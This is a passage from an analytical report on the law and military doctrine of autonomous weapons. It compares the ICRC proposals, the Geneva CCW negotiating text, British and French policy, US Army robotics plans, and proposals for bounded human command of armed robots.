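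The scope of the ban is less certain. The ICRC names weapons that incorporate machine learning as likely examples, but much modern image recognition relies on models that engineers train beforehand and then leave unchanged. Engineers can measure how often such a model mistakes a bus for a troop carrier, even if they cannot fully explain a particular mistake. The ban would cover a great many weapons if "explain" requires an account of the model's inner workings, but far fewer if good test results are enough.

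The second ban covers weapons designed or used to target people directly. One of the ICRC's reasons is that a person's legal protection can depend on intent, which a target profile cannot capture. It gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base during a war. A thief who plans to sell them keeps legal protection from attack, but one who means to help the enemy loses it for the duration of the theft. Sensor data may look much the same for a soldier putting down a rifle to surrender and one about to shoulder it. States also disagree about what a white flag means. Some, including Canada and the United States, take it as a wish to negotiate, while others, including Belgium and France, take it as surrender.

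An army could object that its artillery crews also fire at soldiers they cannot see, some of whom may be trying to surrender. The ICRC distinguishes the two because an artillery crew chooses a particular target at a particular time and place, and can use whatever it knows about that place. The difference is real, but smaller when the crew knows little. The ICRC's case is stronger for robots that would shoot people one after another over a long period. The ICRC warns that large numbers of weapons unable to recognise surrender or injury could leave no survivors, which may violate the rule against denying quarter.

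A weapon that avoids both bans would still have to meet these restrictions:

- It may attack only objects that are military objectives by nature, such as tanks, military radars, warships and missiles.
- Its users must limit how long it operates and over what area.
- They must also limit the scale of its use, including the number of engagements.
- They may use it only where there are no civilians or civilian objects.
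- As far as feasible, a person must be able to supervise it effectively, intervene in time and switch it off. Where that is not feasible, it needs an effective way to destroy or neutralise itself.

The first restriction depends on how stable an object's legal status is. A tank is nearly always a military objective, but a civilian truck becomes one while it carries soldiers to the front and stops being one afterwards, though it looks the same throughout. Under these rules, the example robot could defend an isolated position against incoming missiles, but it could not seek out and attack commandeered farm trucks. It also could not guard a track at night by firing at anyone it classified as an enemy soldier, even if a supervisor had a stop button.

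The ICRC argues that these limits largely match current practice. Armed forces typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians, and almost always with an operator who can intervene. This is good evidence that armed forces can operate within the limits in the situations they have faced so far, but weaker evidence that they would accept them in a war where jamming and large numbers of cheap drones make supervision harder. The ICRC itself warns that armed forces are widening the range of targets and situations in which they use these weapons.

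The historical argument for a treaty is that bans work best before a weapon spreads. States renounced certain exploding bullets in 1868 and banned blinding lasers in 1995, before armies had fielded either. They moved more slowly on landmines, restricting them in 1980 and tightening the restrictions in 1996, before most states agreed to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997. Mines are a useful comparison because they also strike whatever triggers them. But a mine can lie in a field for decades and nobody can call it back, so a robot with a working off switch is less dangerous in that respect. Weapons that choose their own targets may also be more valuable to armed forces than blinding lasers were, which would make them harder to give up.

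### Whether existing law already requires a person to choose

The ICRC argues that the law already requires people to decide to launch an attack and judge whether it is lawful, but that a weapon may then find the particular missile or radar. It does not claim that a person must choose each target, since that would rule out the ship defences it accepts.

The US government agrees that legal duties fall on people but concludes that the law does not require a person to select the target. According to the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual*, the rules on attacks bind persons, not weapons. They do not require a weapon to make legal determinations, even if its software makes factual ones, such as whether to select and engage a target. On this view, the law regulates how commanders behave and what harm they may cause. A commander with good reason to expect that an anti-radar drone will hit only enemy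 radars may let it select its own targets.

Additional Protocol I supports the American reading on the question of selection, since none of its articles on attacks requires a person to pick the individual target. The ICRC acknowledges that states disagree about which limits follow from existing law, and gives this disagreement as a reason for a treaty. However, the duties of verification and proportionality still apply under the American reading. A commander who has little idea what a robot will fire at cannot meet those duties, even if the law does not require human selection.

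Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, makes a more detailed objection in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026). Sari divides the duty to verify a target into four tasks: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding the object's legal status, and confirming that the object about to be struck is the intended one. Even if mobile rocket launchers are always military objectives, an attacker must still establish whether the shape on a sensor is a launcher or a civilian vehicle.

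A weapon that selects its own target has to make the final check itself, after activation. Sari gives the example of the Israeli Harpy drone. People decide that active enemy radars are lawful targets, assemble a library of their signals and set the confidence level required for a match. The drone then finds a transmitter, compares its signal with the library and attacks if it matches, but breaks off if the radar stops transmitting. People delegate more to the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb, because it recognises targets in camera images by features it has learned beforehand.

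Sari argues that this shows people cannot complete every legal assessment before activation, although the ICRC's position requires them to. The ICRC itself says attackers must keep gathering information during an attack where feasible, and after activation the machine gathers much of that information. Sari adds that if nobody may delegate a legal determination, all autonomous weapons are unlawful, a conclusion the ICRC does not accept.

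Sari is right that verification continues after activation. The ICRC could answer that matching a signal to a library is a technical task, and that the user already made the legal judgement by deciding that the library and its error rate were good enough. The dispute is then partly about what to call the matching, and the two positions are closer in practice than they sound. Sari would delegate a verification task only if the operator can anticipate how the system will perform it and account for the result. Sari also notes wide agreement that current systems cannot make proportionality judgements. One of Sari's solutions is a weapon that holds fire whenever an attack might harm civilians or their property, which comes close to the ICRC's restriction to places where neither is present.

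Sari and the ICRC differ on whether to ban a whole class of weapons in advance. Sari's test would exclude a robot that cannot recognise surrender but could allow a future one that can. The ICRC would ban both, partly on ethical grounds. Existing law alone does not clearly support a ban that broad, so the ICRC needs a treaty to get it.

### Public conscience and the nine-country survey

Some opponents of autonomous weapons also appeal to the Martens Clause, which dates from 1899. In cases that treaties do not cover, the clause leaves civilians and combatants under the protection of established custom, the principles of humanity and "the dictates of public conscience". They argue that if people everywhere find it abhorrent for machines to kill, that should count in law. The ICRC's 2025 paper bases its case on the rules of attack rather than the clause.

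The best recent evidence comes from *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026). In January 2026, the polling company Ipsos surveyed 1,000 people online for the study in each of nine countries: China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The researchers registered their plan before collecting data. Respondents rated six military uses of AI on a seven-point scale from "not at all appropriate" to "completely appropriate". Three uses were lethal and three were not, and each set ranged from advice to full automation.

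| Degree of automation | Non-lethal use | Lethal use |
|---|---|---|
| Decision support | Finding enemy supply routes in satellite images | Identifying possible targets for future air strikes |
| Human in the loop | Recommending safe evacuation routes | Suggesting attack options during combat |
| Autonomous | Controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications | Detecting and destroying enemy units without human intervention |

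Respondents consistently supported the non-lethal uses more than the lethal ones, and support fell as automation increased. The fully autonomous lethal system had the least support in all nine countries, which were China and eight democracies with quite different security worries. These results fit the ICRC's decision to focus on the critical functions and leave most other military uses of AI alone.

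But the survey did not find general opposition to military AI. Support for lethal uses correlated strongly with support for non-lethal ones. The best predictor of support across all six uses was a belief that AI benefits society, followed by hawkish views on military force. Moral opposition to machines making life-and-death decisions without human control was linked to lower support mainly for the fully autonomous lethal system. The researchers were surprised that people who saw more risks in AI were more supportive of its military use. These people may have thought their own country could not safely go without it.

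The wording of the last question is a serious limitation for the treaty debate, because it describes a defence system that destroys "enemy units", which could mean soldiers, tanks or both. The ICRC would ban the use of such a system against soldiers and allow it against tanks under restrictions, and the survey cannot show whether the public draws the same line. Each combination of lethality and automation also had only one example, so some of the differences may come from the examples. For instance, people may like safe evacuation routes for reasons unrelated to automation. The sample left out Ukraine, Russia, Israel, India and several other countries with a large stake in these weapons, and Jungherr and colleagues do not present it as a measure of world opinion.

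Even a perfect survey could not settle the legal question. States make the law of war through treaties and custom, and no treaty specifies how to measure public conscience or what level of disapproval would be enough. Lawyers also disagree about whether the Martens Clause can forbid a weapon by itself or only guides the interpretation of other rules. The survey is better evidence that governments could agree to limits on autonomous killing without offending their publics.

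### The negotiating text in Geneva

Governments have discussed these limits mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The Congressional Research Service notes that international forums have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons. A group of government experts (the GGE on LAWS) has been working on a definition and possible rules. Its *Rolling text* (2025), dated December 18, contains wording on which the group had provisionally found consensus, on the understanding that no part was final until everything was agreed.

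Under this text, a lethal autonomous weapon system combines weapons with other technology and can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator taking part in those tasks. The definition still covers such a system if an operator set the parameters of its targets, or if it can be used without killing anyone. The example robot would therefore be covered if an operator told it to attack any tank in a valley and it found the tanks itself.

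Neither the American directive's definition nor the ICRC's includes the word "identify". The experts removed it from their own text in May 2025 and restored it that December. Sari wants it removed again and criticises the idea that identifying and selecting are separate functions, each performed entirely by a person or entirely by a machine. In NATO's targeting procedure, people and systems narrow down possible targets over many stages, from political guidance to a final check just before a strike. If a weapon must identify, select and engage targets alone to fit the definition, a government might claim that a small human contribution to identification exempts its weapon from the rules. This is a good criticism of any definition built on a list of functions, including the ICRC's. Sari would still keep "select and engage", but would treat identification as part of selection.

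In substance, the December text follows the ICRC's proposal in some places and is weaker in others.

| Issue | ICRC proposal | Geneva text, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable weapons | Ban | Ban on use if nobody can anticipate and limit the effects as the law requires |
| Weapons that target people | Ban | No specific ban |
| Types of target | Military objectives by nature | "Military objects" |
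| Time, area and number of engagements | Binding limits | Limits that states "should" set |
| Civilians nearby | No use where civilians are present | A defined perimeter, to make harm less likely |
| Stopping the weapon | Supervision, intervention and deactivation where feasible, otherwise self-destruction or neutralisation | Timely deactivation, self-destruction or similar mechanisms, or both |

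The text also calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". This adds control to the American standard of human judgment, but "context-appropriate" allows about as much discretion as "appropriate". One clause calls for the "assessment of legal obligations by a human". Sari reads a later version of this clause as making a person answerable for the assessment, while the ICRC's approach would require a person to make it. A treaty with this wording could therefore repeat the dispute over existing law in the new rules.

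By July 2026 the experts' draft report no longer contained the restriction on targets. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called the draft a strong enough basis for negotiations but asked for two additions. One would restrict these weapons to military objectives by nature. The other would ban any that react to the "presence, proximity or contact" of people, wording that closely follows the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines. The ICRC also warned that police forces might adopt such weapons and that criminals or armed groups might obtain them. The experts met for the last time from August 31 to September 4, and UNODA, the UN disarmament office, lists a final report from the group.

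### Russia, China and the November 2026 decision

Russia has long argued that the existing law of war is sufficient and that states do not need a new treaty on autonomous weapons. China has supported a ban in principle, but only on a narrow class of weapons. In a 2022 working paper, it called autonomous weapons unacceptable if they are lethal, operate without human control throughout a task, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all five features to be banned, almost any weapon with an off switch would remain legal. For example, a robot that shot soldiers on a track at night could be legal under the Chinese approach as long as a commander could stop it, whereas the ICRC would ban it.

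Supporters of a treaty had some reason for optimism before the CCW's review conference in November 2026. Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject on October 29. Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, had proposed 15 days of negotiations in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028. A group of seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted a draft within a year.

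The conference needed the consent of all 128 parties, and it ended on November 21 with a weaker decision. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), relaying the Guardian's reporting, attributes the failure, which followed an all-night session, to Russia. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the failure to American opposition as well. Bot Mutiny had reported before the conference that both countries were trying to block binding rules.

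The parties did agree that experts will start drafting rules, and gave them two years to do so. This is progress after 13 years of discussion, and the experts can start from the December text. However, they must "elaborate by consensus" an instrument, so any party can block the result, and the decision leaves open whether the instrument will be legally binding. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, calls the outcome minimal. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The two additions it requested in August, on people and on types of target, are also still open to negotiation.

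States that want binding rules could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as they did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. They would not need Russian or American consent, but the treaty would bind only the states that joined it, and the United States, Russia and China have not joined either of the earlier treaties.

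## British, French and army field doctrine on human involvement

Armed forces have to tell their engineers and commanders what a robot may do, even if the Geneva talks never produce a treaty. Britain and France have done so in their own documents, and both hold that the right human role depends on the task and the setting. The American directive has an operator select the targets of a semi-autonomous weapon, but neither Britain nor France reserves one step of the engagement sequence for a person. The US Army has divided the work in another way, by listing the jobs it wants robots to do.

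### The case for letting each force decide

The UK Ministry of Defence, in *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), compares AI with electricity. People who plan a major system, such as a warship, decide what it should do and then deal with the hazards through design, testing and operating rules. They do not begin by debating whether anything electrical can be safe. The ministry wants to treat AI the same way, because limits set at the start would risk being "arbitrary, constraining and habitually out-dated".

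The analogy is weak, since wiring does not pick out targets. A better argument is that combat can change within minutes. France's Defence Ethics Committee makes this argument in the French Ministry of the Armed Forces' *Opinion on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Technologies by the French Armed Forces* (2025), writing that forces must be able to automate certain tasks when an enemy attacks with more weapons than people can handle or sends automated systems of its own. Suppose the example robot guards a base against drones. One drone arrives at noon, and an operator has time to look at it, but at dusk thirty arrive together. The base commander can tell these situations apart much better than an official who wrote a rule two years earlier.

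The British Ministry of Defence gives the example of a ship using autonomy to defend itself against hypersonic missiles. But it denies that "more autonomous" necessarily means "more capable", and its default is for people and machines to work as a team.

A military's own documents can also cover more than a weapons treaty would. The Red Cross proposal leaves out software that marks a target for a person to attack, but a defence ministry can set rules for that software, the people who train it and the officer who relies on it.

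None of this is an argument against having a legal minimum. A commander can always require more human involvement than a treaty does, so the argument for flexibility is about how much involvement a commander may remove.

### What Britain means by context-appropriate involvement

British policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. A person could supervise the weapon in real time or control it by setting its operational parameters beforehand, and the Ministry of Defence decides case by case which is suitable. *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, a research paper sponsored by the ministry, also treats the human role as varying with the use and the type of system, though it does not state policy.

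British doctrine allows a weapon to choose its own targets, because setting its parameters can be enough human involvement. An operator might tell the example robot to fire at incoming drones within 500 metres of a base for the next hour, and then leave it alone. American policy would classify that robot as an autonomous weapon, but under British doctrine the operator may have been as involved as the situation requires.

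Britain's best-known promise is the ministry's statement that the country has no fully autonomous weapons and "no intention of developing them". In context, these are weapons that identify, select and attack without context-appropriate human involvement, so the promise rules out much less than a casual reader might suppose.

In Article 36's *New UK Government position on "autonomous weapons"*, members of the UK Stop Killer Robots campaign welcomed the government's admission that there is a line machines should not cross, but objected that the policy lacked detail. Richard Moyes, the head of Article 36, sat on the ministry's AI ethics advisory panel, which helped with the ministry's general ethical principles but had no part in its policy on autonomous weapons.

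Parallel Parliament's *Autonomous Weapons* (2022) records that a member of the House of Lords also asked whether officers would get guidance on which weapons, practices and uses were acceptable. Baroness Goldie replied for the government in September 2022 that officials and military colleagues were still exploring how to put the policy into practice.

### The duties in JSP 936

The UK Ministry of Defence declined to list acceptable and unacceptable systems in its internal directive *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024). It argues that compliance depends on how a system does something, not on what it does. It accepts that some ideas may be impossible to carry out responsibly, but thinks it "much more likely" that a team following the directive can find a responsible way to proceed.

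In place of a list, the directive sets duties. Among other things, the people responsible for a system must:

- state where human involvement takes place and who is accountable, for every agreed context of use, and look again if the context changes;
- analyse how functions divide between people and AI in every mode, to ensure that people remain accountable for the effects and in control of them;
- define the conditions in which the AI is meant to work, and constrain its behaviour, for instance by area, time or function;
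- assess the effects on everyone involved, including the targets of military action;
- withdraw a system that behaves outside acceptable bounds until someone at the right level has reviewed it.

These duties would require the example robot's project team to record how people control the robot in each mode and name who is responsible for each. For example, an operator might approve each shot in one mode but set only the area and hours in another. A general statement that a human remains in control would not be enough. If a platoon moved the robot from open country to a town, the context would change, and the team would have to examine the arrangement again.

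JSP 936 also has a wide scope, covering object recognition in surveillance equipment, software that allocates tasks between crewed and uncrewed vehicles, and logistics planning. It would apply to an unarmed robot that marks trucks for a distant drone, although the American directive does not cover unarmed platforms.

Who approves a use of AI depends on its ethical risk. Single services and similar organisations can approve uses with minor or moderate risk, while major risks go to defence-wide committees. Severe and critical risks go to the second permanent secretary (a senior civil servant) or, exceptionally, to ministers. The rating reflects the risk that remains after safeguards, so a team could get a robot gun approved at a lower level by persuading reviewers that it is well protected against error. However, the ministry singles out AI in "kinetic effects", meaning physical force, for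 special attention.

The directive's duties are less strict than the word "must" suggests. The ministry describes it as in many ways an "ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools were still in development. Teams that cannot comply may adapt the requirements if they assess and manage the added risk, so the directive alone does not prove that a given project has met them.

### The French line between partial and full autonomy

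France has tried harder to define what it will not use. Florence Parly, then the armed forces minister, said in April 2019 that "Terminator will not parade on Bastille Day", and the government renounced fully autonomous lethal weapons. In its *Opinion on the Integration of Autonomy into Lethal Weapon Systems* (2021), the French Defence Ethics Committee worked out which weapons that refusal should cover. The committee does not make law but advises the minister, and one of its members said in War on the Rocks that it reports to the minister directly.

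The committee sees no particular ethical issue in a weapon holding its altitude, observing, camouflaging itself or keeping contact. It also sets aside simple mechanisms such as a sea mine that detects a warship. It is concerned with weapons in which software makes decisions about critical functions, and it divides these weapons into two categories.

*Avis sur l'intégration de l'autonomie dans les systèmes d'armes létaux* (Comité d'éthique de la défense, 2021) allows a "partially autonomous lethal weapon system" to identify, classify, intercept and engage targets. Commanders must first assess the situation and assign it those tasks, "within time and space limits and under conditions". The system must also have safeguards against failure, misuse and commanders giving up their own duties. The French original describes such systems as lethal weapons that integrate autonomy but remain under human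 control. This is clearer than the English "partially autonomous", since a machine may perform one of these tasks entirely alone.

A *lethal autonomous weapon system* can change its own rules of operation, especially those on engaging targets, and go beyond the framework people set for it. It can also act without a human command assessing the situation. The committee would refuse to use, make or export such weapons. It argues that they would break the chain of command, conflict with the constitutional arrangements for controlling the armed forces, put compliance with the law of war in doubt and undermine the dignity of French soldiers.

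France classifies weapons by whether the machine can change its own mission, while American policy classifies them by who selects the target. Suppose a commander orders the example robot to destroy any enemy tank in a certain valley before dawn, and it finds three and fires. Under the American directive it is an autonomous weapon, but the French committee could class it as partially autonomous and acceptable. If the robot drove into the next valley because it calculated that more tanks would be there, it would be changing its own mission, which the committee does not accept.

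Usage varies even within France. A parliamentary report of July 2020 defined lethal autonomous weapons as those that choose and engage targets in a changing environment without human intervention. That definition would probably cover the robot in the first valley.

The committee sets rules for the weapons it would allow. For each mission, commanders should set the target to be reached, the limits of time and space, the constraints and the rules of engagement. Only the chain of command may cancel a mission in progress or change its targets. If an urgent situation calls for a new framework, the chain of command must explicitly validate it. One robot may not give another a mission outside the original framework without the same validation. The committee also wants machine learning limited to the time between missions, so that people can control the data and any changes to the system.

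Within these rules, commanders have wide discretion over how closely to control each piece of equipment in each setting. The committee does not rule out delegating targeting or opening fire to the equipment, but leaves that decision to a risk analysis. Under its 2025 opinion, which keeps this approach, evaluating risks and deciding whether to accept them "must remain human prerogatives", but commanders may adjust how much a system automates. The opinion's list of possible uses includes "targeting support, or even targeting".

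### Whether these standards have an outer limit

The main objection to both approaches is that they require forces to think carefully but don't set clear limits. British policy is partly circular, because a weapon is unacceptable if it lacks "context-appropriate human involvement" and the ministry judges what the context requires. An officer cannot tell from that phrase alone whether a particular weapon is forbidden.

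The French standard rules out fully autonomous systems, but the committee notes that these "do not yet exist", so the limit probably constrains the armed forces little for now. The committee also concedes that overriding a weapon's specifications might sometimes bring an advantage that commanders would accept. It concludes that the dividing line must rest on technical or organisational safeguards. That is sensible engineering advice, though outsiders will seldom be able to inspect those safeguards.

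Neither the British nor the French standard of human involvement rules out a robot that guards a track at night and shoots people its software classifies as enemy soldiers. The Red Cross would ban such a robot. A British commander could argue that choosing the track, the hours and the type of target was enough involvement in such a remote place. A French commander could write the same choices into a mission framework. Both commanders would still need a legal review, which the robot could fail because it might not recognise surrender.

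Defenders of these doctrines can reply that the law of war still limits what robots may do. The British and French governments both say they must obey it, and the British ministry rejects any weapon that cannot satisfy the law's principles. This constrains the use of a robot that cannot tell a soldier from a farmer. The law is less helpful where governments disagree about what it requires, and the ministry that wants a weapon also conducts its legal review.

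The objection is therefore largely right about who or what a machine may attack, but the documents do impose some constraints. The French rule that a machine may not enlarge its own mission excludes some designs that engineers might find attractive, such as a swarm whose members assign each other new areas in which to look for targets. The British duties require officials to record who controls what, and a later investigator could hold them to that record.

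### How the US Army gives robots roles

Armies also divide the work more simply, by naming jobs. The U.S. Army Training and Doctrine Command (2016) did so in a draft robotics strategy for the period to 2040. The final version appeared in March 2017. According to the U.S. Army's *'Mad scientists' discuss emerging tech as Army releases strategy on robots*, it kept the draft's five aims: better situational awareness, lighter physical and mental loads, supply, movement and protection.

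The draft assigned roles by period:

- From 2016 to 2020, ground robots would carry a squad's supplies, small ones would help with reconnaissance, and others would clear routes and dispose of bombs. Trucks would begin to follow a crewed leader.
- From 2021 to 2030, convoys would no longer need a crew in the lead vehicle. Robots would help evacuate casualties, swarms would watch larger areas, and the first uncrewed combat vehicles would arrive.
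- From 2031 to 2040, armed robots on the ground and in the air would work alone or in pairs to destroy important targets deep in enemy territory.

The support jobs also include relaying communications. The order of the list is roughly what one would expect if an army started with useful work that raises few legal problems, though technology also affected it. The command considered off-road driving the hardest problem for ground vehicles. Ukraine's robots already do many of the jobs early in the list.

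The command wanted people "in-the-loop or on-the-loop" for all robots. Its examples were lethal systems for the first and automated vehicles for the second. This matches the division between firing and driving, but it was an aim in a planning document, not an order to troops.

A robot's role also depends more on its equipment than on its chassis. The draft describes one medium-sized robot that could carry supplies on one mission, a chemical sensor on the next, and a surveillance device on a third. The command expected the available payloads to include "lethal capabilities" by the 2020s. An army that approves a robot to carry supplies has therefore not decided what else the robot may be used for.

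### Rating 205 Army tasks

In *Potential for Army Integration of Autonomous Systems by Warfighting Function* (2019), Thomas Ryan, a US Army major, and Vikram Mittal, an engineer at the US Military Academy, rated how much autonomy, at most, each of the 205 tasks that make up the Army's missions could take. On their scale, 0 means people do everything, 1 means a machine helps, 2 means a person manages the machine, and 3 means the machine works alone. Cruise control would score 1, and a car that drives itself with a person ready to take over would score 2.

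They drew six rules from federal policies and strategies. Machines should take work that is dangerous, dull or heavy in computation. People should hold command positions and do jobs that depend on human contact, such as a chaplain's. Autonomy must not make the Army worse at its missions. The last rule, which is stricter than the American directive, requires human judgment, or what they call a "human-in-the-loop", for any activity that involves killing a person.

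The study prints scores for groups of tasks rather than for all 205. A selection shows the pattern:

| Highest level of autonomy | Examples of tasks |
|---|---|
| 2–3 | Logistics, reconnaissance, bomb disposal, physical security, air and missile defence |
| 1–2 | Intelligence support to targeting, coordinating fires, moving troops, occupying an area, health services |
| 0–1 | Direct fire, fire support, tactical manoeuvre, command post operations, police operations |

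Ryan and Mittal conclude that intelligence, protection and supply have the most to gain from automation, but the Army was putting more of its effort into intelligence, firepower and manoeuvre. They point out that about 70 percent of the soldiers deployed in the "Global War on Terrorism" worked in protection and supply, so automating those jobs could remove many more people from danger or free them for combat.

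The ratings are expert judgments, and they depend heavily on the rules. Direct fire scores low because the authors had already decided that a person must take part in killing, so the score is not independent evidence for that principle. Some groupings are also too coarse. "Mobility operations" score 0–1 because the authors class them as a direct use of force, but in Army usage they include breaching obstacles and clearing routes, which the robotics strategy had made an early priority for robots. An engineer would do better to rate finding, marking and blowing up a mine as separate functions.

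The study is still good evidence of how much an army could automate without automating the decision to kill. Even under a strict rule about killing, Ryan and Mittal found that machines could do most of the work in large areas. Air and missile defence also scores high, on the reasoning that it does not require killing people. That reasoning holds for missiles, but less clearly for aircraft with pilots.

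### What a commander could still do within the words

These documents control robots through five drafting devices, and each leaves a commander some room.

The French committee's 2021 opinion excludes "non-lethal decision support systems", much as the American directive excludes unarmed platforms. A commander could therefore have an unarmed robot find, identify and rank targets, then pass the list to a gun crew. Someone must still order the gun to fire, but neither text specifies how carefully that person must check the list. JSP 936 partly addresses this for British forces because it covers the recognition software.

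A French commander can keep a weapon in the acceptable category by setting "time and space limits". The phrase has no stated maximum, so the limits might be a crossroads for ten minutes or a valley for a week. As a mission gets longer and covers more ground, it becomes harder to show that the commander assessed the situation in which the robot eventually fires.

The Army's draft strategy lists jobs for robots, which would "carry equipment, weapons, ammunition, water, food, and other supplies". A commander could follow this list exactly and still mount a machine gun on the carrier, because the list doesn't forbid other uses. A list would restrict a commander only if it ruled out all other jobs and applied to each payload.

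The French opinion of 2025 would let commanders adjust the "level of automation of certain functions". At the base under drone attack, the commander could switch the gun from waiting for approval to firing under supervision, and leave it in that mode after the attack ended. JSP 936 requires teams to analyse every mode beforehand, but does not specify when a commander must switch back. A rule returning the gun to the mode that requires approval after a fixed time would be easy to add.

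**Requiring approval.** The two countries require approval at different stages. The French committee wants the chain of command to "explicitly validate" a new mission framework, which involves a person close to the use of force. It names no rank, however, so a lieutenant with delegated authority could arguably approve the change by radio in under a minute. Britain sends the riskiest projects to the second permanent secretary, "or Ministers by exception". That approval is harder to get, but it covers the project, so a commander who stays within the approved context could use the weapon repeatedly without asking again.

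## The case for deciding on force in advance through bounded orders

British and French doctrine let a commander set limits on an attack and then leave a weapon to act within them. Several researchers argue that this is still a human decision on force, made in advance. The commander fixes the type of target, the area, the hours and the conditions for reporting back, and the machine carries out the order. On this view, people must give the orders but may delegate carrying them out, whether that involves moving or shooting. A robot may therefore fire within its orders, but even an unarmed robot may not drive somewhere nobody sent it.

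Van Diggelen, van den Bosch and two colleagues at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, distinguish two kinds of control in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023). In "prior control", a person decides before a moral problem arises, and in "realtime control", the person decides as it arises. Their example of prior control is a guided torpedo. People decide to attack before the torpedo leaves the ship, and it only carries out their decision.

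An officer who decides in advance, with a map, a legal adviser and an hour to think, may well decide better than an operator with four seconds and a shaky video picture. The TNO researchers add that remote steering fails when the radio link is poor, when events move too fast, or when there are too many robots to steer. They had eight soldiers carry out a virtual-reality search mission with an unarmed, dog-shaped robot. Some thought human control important but did not want to approve many of the robot's actions, which the researchers took as a reason to invest in prior control. However, participants felt less in control when the robot was out of sight, which is when prior control would be most useful.

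### Advance control directives

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) proposes that a commander sign an "advance control directive" for what a machine will do when nobody can usefully intervene. The model is the advance care directive, in which a patient records which treatments to give or withhold once the patient can no longer decide. People may be unable to intervene usefully because events are too fast, as when a defensive weapon fires at an incoming missile, or so slow that overseers stop paying attention, as when an underwater vehicle cruises for weeks.

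Most of the work is done before the directive is signed. A team that includes the commander, lawyers, engineers and simulation experts simulates the mission many times, slowing down fast missions and speeding up slow ones so that people can examine each decision at a human pace. The team uses these simulations to write the directive, which sets out the actions the machine may take and the conditions that trigger them. In the field, the machine compares what it senses with the scenarios in the directive, acts within the limits, and keeps a record for the commander to read when communications return.

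The directive would describe the machine and its weaknesses, the terrain and weather in which it works reliably, the missions it may perform, and the law that applies. It would also record the commander's goals and attitude to risk, and who is responsible for each function. The commander would have to be properly informed before signing it. Devitt argues that a commander who received only part of the relevant information has not really decided, and courts likewise give less weight to a patient's directive if the patient had only one hurried conversation about it.

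Devitt counts smart torpedoes sent to disable a ship among the less controversial uses, along with robots that search tunnels for trapped miners. For weapons that choose their own targets, Devitt claims only that if a particular use is justified at all, a directive should set out the justification and make it open to scrutiny.

The medical comparison also supplies evidence against the proposal, as Devitt acknowledges. Studies of advance care directives have often found no link between them and better outcomes. A patient's condition changes quickly near the end of life, and earlier conversations rarely cover what happens. Devitt replies that planners can restrict a machine to the functions for which planning works, and that a machine will not depart from the agreed plan. The restriction would help, but sticking to the plan may not, because if the situation has changed, the machine will carry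 out the wrong one.

### Command in place of control

Treaty negotiators and ethicists often ask for "meaningful human control", meaning human involvement that goes beyond formal approval. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) consider this the wrong standard for armed forces. They take it to mean that an operator watches a system and can intervene. An enemy can attack the radio link that such supervision needs, and supervising uses up the time that automation saves.

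Hepworth and colleagues would replace it with mission command for robots, a practice that goes back to the Prussian army. A commander explains the purpose of a mission, the result wanted and the acceptable risk, and a subordinate works out how to achieve that result. Devitt expects orders for machines to be more detailed than orders for people, with many branches spelled out beforehand, whereas Hepworth and colleagues avoid detailed instructions and rely on the machine to interpret the commander's intent.

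They illustrate the idea with a fictional ground vehicle. A soldier is badly wounded and needs surgery, but enemy air defences keep aircraft away. The vehicle offers the commander three routes to the field hospital:

- across open ground, which is fastest and easiest for the enemy to detect;
- off-road under trees, with a moderate risk of detection and possible obstacles;
- along steep, narrow terrain, which is well hidden but slow and might exhaust the battery.

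The commander picks the second option and tells the vehicle to put concealment ahead of speed. The vehicle must report at once if the risk of detection rises above a set level. If a deviation adds more than 5 percent to the travel time, it must notify the commander and recommend what to do.

The trail is dry, and the vehicle raises dust that could reveal its position. It slows down, which adds 2 to 3 percent to the journey. This is within its authority, so it carries on and sends a short message. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the only suitable detour adds 7 percent. The vehicle reports this, but the message does not get through, and it takes the detour anyway. The commander learns of the detour partway through and approves it, and the soldier reaches the surgeons alive.

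The 5 percent rule is the best part of this order because it turns a vague wish to avoid delay into a number the vehicle can calculate, and it separates small adjustments from changes the commander wants to hear about. But "Notify me with a recommendation" could mean that the vehicle must wait for an answer or only that it must send a message. Hepworth and colleagues treat the detour as unapproved but in keeping with the commander's intent, something a good sergeant might also have done. The vehicle thus gained discretion when the commander lost contact with it, which is probably the right default for a casualty who needs surgery. The story is invented, so it shows how such an order could work but is not evidence that a real vehicle would choose well.

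### An order that covers firing

Suppose the commander gives the example robot the same kind of order for its machine gun. The robot must guard a bridge for an hour and stop enemy ground robots from crossing.

| Part of the order | Evacuation | Guarding the bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Get the casualty to surgery | Keep enemy ground robots from crossing |
| Left to the machine | Path and speed | Which robot to shoot, and when |
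| Limits | Chosen route, low exposure | This bridge, one hour, 40 rounds |
| Reason to report | More than 5 percent extra travel time | Any person within 200 metres |
| If the link fails | Continue and report later | Hold fire |

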